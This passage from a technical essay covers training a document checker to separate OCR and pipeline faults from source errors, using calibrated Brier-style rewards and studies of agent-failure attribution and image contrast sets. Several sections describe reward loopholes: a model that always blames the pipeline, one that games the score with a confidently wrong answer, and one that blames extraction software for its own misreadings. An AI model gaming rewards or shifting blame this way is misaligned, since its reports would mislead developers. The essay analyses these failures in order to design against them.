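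In KIE-HVQA, the source is never wrong. As Lee and colleagues point out, its images hide characters but don't alter them. A model trained on it might mark a blurred digit in the supplier's total, but it would not have been trained to report a clear digit that the supplier typed wrongly.

A developer can create the missing cases the same way as the test contracts, by planting an error in the source or by damaging the text of a correct source during conversion. Each record should include the intended text, the printed page and what the model received.

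In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a model to find mistakes in the work of teams of AI agents. They took successful runs, corrupted one step, and kept a run only if its final answer became wrong. For runs that had failed on their own, DeepSeek-R1 proposed corrections one step at a time until one made the run succeed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 examples with a known faulty step.

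On a separate set of hand-built failures, the trained 8-billion-parameter model named the right agent 63.8% of the time and the right step 20.7% of the time. The same model scored 39.5% and 3.5% before training, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.0% and 19.0%. In another case, the agents had named the wrong region as the one with the highest infant formula sales. The untrained model blamed a programming error at step 6. The trained model traced the mistake to step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date.

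The reward gave a model 61% of the credit for the step if it named one next to the faulty step. This would be a bad idea for documents, because the author and the conversion software are next to each other in the chain, and confusing them leads to false accusations.

Some documents have more than one fault. *Aegis* (2025), another method for creating agent failures, allows for this by using the full list of planted errors as the correct answer. A model trained this way on the contract with both a typing error and a missing delivery line would have to find both to get full credit.

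The damage also has to be realistic. According to *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026), artificial noise is usually spread evenly over the characters, while real OCR errors cluster in short words with little context. A model trained on evenly spread noise may learn to recognise artificial damage but miss real OCR errors.

The damage also differs between OCR programs. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a study of the script used for Hindi, blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.6% to 112% but hardly changed EasyOCR's. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.) A model trained on damage from only one of these programs would poorly predict how blur affects the other's output.

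### What the reward teaches

Suppose the pipeline is at fault in 70% of the training cases, and the clues are rarely enough to identify the cause. If the model earns one point for naming the right cause, always blaming the pipeline earns an average of 0.7 points per case. Blaming it in a random 70% of cases earns an average of at most 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The model therefore learns to blame the pipeline unless the clues make another cause more likely.

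Asking for a probability works better. Let q be the model's stated probability that the pipeline is at fault. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the pipeline is at fault and q² if it isn't. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can remove the second term by stating q = p. When p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so the model no longer benefits from exaggerating its certainty.

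Now suppose the developer releases the model to users whose pipeline is at fault in only 10% of cases. If the model still states 0.7, its average penalty is 0.45, compared with 0.09 for stating 0.1. Even stating 0.5 every time would be better, with an average penalty of 0.25. The model was perfectly calibrated in training, but what it learned about the training documents isn't true of the new ones.

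The model needs to learn the signs of a good or bad pipeline instead of one fixed rate. Suppose three quarters of the training documents are phone photographs, where the pipeline is at fault in 90% of cases, and the rest are clean exports, where it is at fault in 10%. The overall rate is still 70%. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 for the photographs and 0.1 for the exports has an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for a model that always assigns 0.7. If the new users upload only clean exports, its penalty stays at 0.09 without further training.

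These signs can also mislead. New users might have software that drops rows from clean exports. If the developer measures how often the pipeline is at fault for these users, Bayes' rule gives a correction. The odds of a pipeline fault were 7 to 3 in training and are 1 to 9 for the new users, so the developer should divide the model's odds by 21. A probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, then becomes about 48%. This correction assumes that each cause leaves the same clues in both groups of documents.

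### Rewards for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward of this kind on question answering. The model gives an answer and the probability q that it is right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best choice is q = p, and the average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

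This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so training encourages the model to be accurate and to report its confidence honestly.

Without the point for a right answer, the model could avoid every penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty, another common way to score probabilities, would leave this loophole open even if right answers earned the point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

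The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs that could include both, one or neither of the two needed for the answer. An extracted contract may similarly lack a line that explains its total. With an ordinary reward for right answers, the model's calibration error was 0.37. With the new reward, it was 0.03, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Prompting the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

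A document checker has to divide its confidence among four possible causes. When Damani and colleagues' model answered unfamiliar questions several times, its confidence in the competing answers could add up to more than 100%. Requiring the checker to give probabilities for all four causes at once, totaling 100%, would prevent this. It would also close the loophole, since the checker couldn't choose an easy cause to be certain about.

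Three later studies have extended these rewards, though none is about documents. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a whole distribution of answers, which is close to what this task needs. *RL-ARC* (2026) also takes into account the model's confidence in its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with training towards calibrated uncertainty targets.

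### Training a model to look again

A calibrated model can still be unsure, and often it can learn more only by looking at the page. Researchers have tried to encourage this in several ways. *DeepEyes* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to zoom into images. *olmOCR 2* (2025) mentions DianJin-OCR-R1, a model that learned to reason more about difficult parts of a document. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) cites two systems that are rewarded for intermediate steps when they use code to examine an image.

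But a model can enlarge part of an image without using what the enlargement shows. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepEyes a photograph of a woman holding up a TV remote as if taking a picture. The model enlarged the whole remote but still identified it as a smartphone. When the researchers showed it only the enlarged image in a new conversation, it correctly identified a TV remote. A document checker could make the same mistake by enlarging a printed total of 7,910 and reporting it as 7,010.

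To prevent this, Lin and colleagues trained models on contrast sets. Each set pairs one question with several versions of a photograph that differ only in a small object, such as a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model that ignores the object can't tell the versions apart, so its chances of answering correctly on each version add up to at most 1. With three versions, its chance of getting all of them right is at most (1/3)³, or 1 in 27.

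Their training method, CrossRPO, compares each answer only with other answers to the same version. It then multiplies the advantage by

1 + λ × (product of the shares of right answers on the other versions),

where λ is 0.5. A right answer therefore counts for more if the model usually gets the other versions right. A model that always answers "smartphone" gets no reward for the habit, because its answers to any one version are all right or all wrong.

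At the highest resolution, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 34.6% of the sets before training and 63.3% after training with the special reward. With ordinary GRPO on the same data, it solved 59.3%. At a low resolution of one million pixels, ordinary GRPO did better, with 50.2% compared with 46.9%. On photographs of real, unedited changes, it also did better at every resolution except the highest. The training data therefore seem to have mattered more than the special reward.

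The four contracts in which the model sees the same price table, but with different causes, would make a good contrast set. A model that always blamed extraction could never get all four right, and one that guessed without checking would have at most a 1 in 256 chance. But each cause would then be equally common in training, so a developer would have to train the model further with the causes at realistic rates, or correct its probabilities as described above.

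### Side effects

A model trained to suspect its pipeline may blame the pipeline for the model's own mistakes. If the reward treats "extraction dropped a line" and "I misread the total" as the same answer, there is no penalty for blaming the software for a misreading. The developer can prevent this by scoring the two answers separately and deducting points when the model blames extraction but the record shows that the software delivered the text intact. The developer has to collect misreadings as they happen, and they become rarer as the model improves, so the developer may need to look for them in faint or crowded scans.

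Training to look again can also make a model check too much. At one million pixels, Lin and colleagues' larger model (27 billion parameters) used about 60,000 tokens per contrast set, up from 32,000 before training. At the highest resolution, it used 409,000 tokens and solved 71.5% of sets, slightly fewer than the 72.9% it solved with 128,000 tokens at four million pixels. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it didn't penalize extra tokens. At one million pixels, the smaller model used fewer tokens after training than before, so the increase isn't inevitable.

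A small penalty for each check would discourage the model from checking when it is already nearly certain. If the probability that the pipeline is at fault is 70%, a check that settles the question reduces the average Brier penalty by 0.21. If the probability is already 98%, the reduction is only 0.0196. With a penalty of 0.02 per check, the model would gain from checking in the first case but not in the second.

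What a model learns from this training may not carry over to other material. Damani and colleagues reduced calibration error to 0.03, but it was still 0.21 on six other collections of questions, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward. For a version trained on mathematics, they first had the model imitate examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This lowered its calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model trained by He and colleagues also started with imitation and kept its scores on ordinary OCR questions, but those questions are a much narrower test.

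A model may also learn to trust the wrong OCR program. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* reports that Unlimited-OCR beats DeepSeek-OCR on documents in Latin, Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts, but makes more word errors on clean pages in Devanagari. A document checker that had learned to prefer Unlimited-OCR would therefore often choose the less accurate transcript of a Hindi contract.

New file types may cause even more trouble. Lost ligatures and merged columns are signs of damage in a PDF, but a spreadsheet that has lost its last 400 rows shows neither. A developer can test for this before release by leaving spreadsheets out of the training data and trying the model on them. If the model gives the same probability for complete and shortened spreadsheets, even when it could check the number of rows, it hasn't learned to look for signs of damage in this format.
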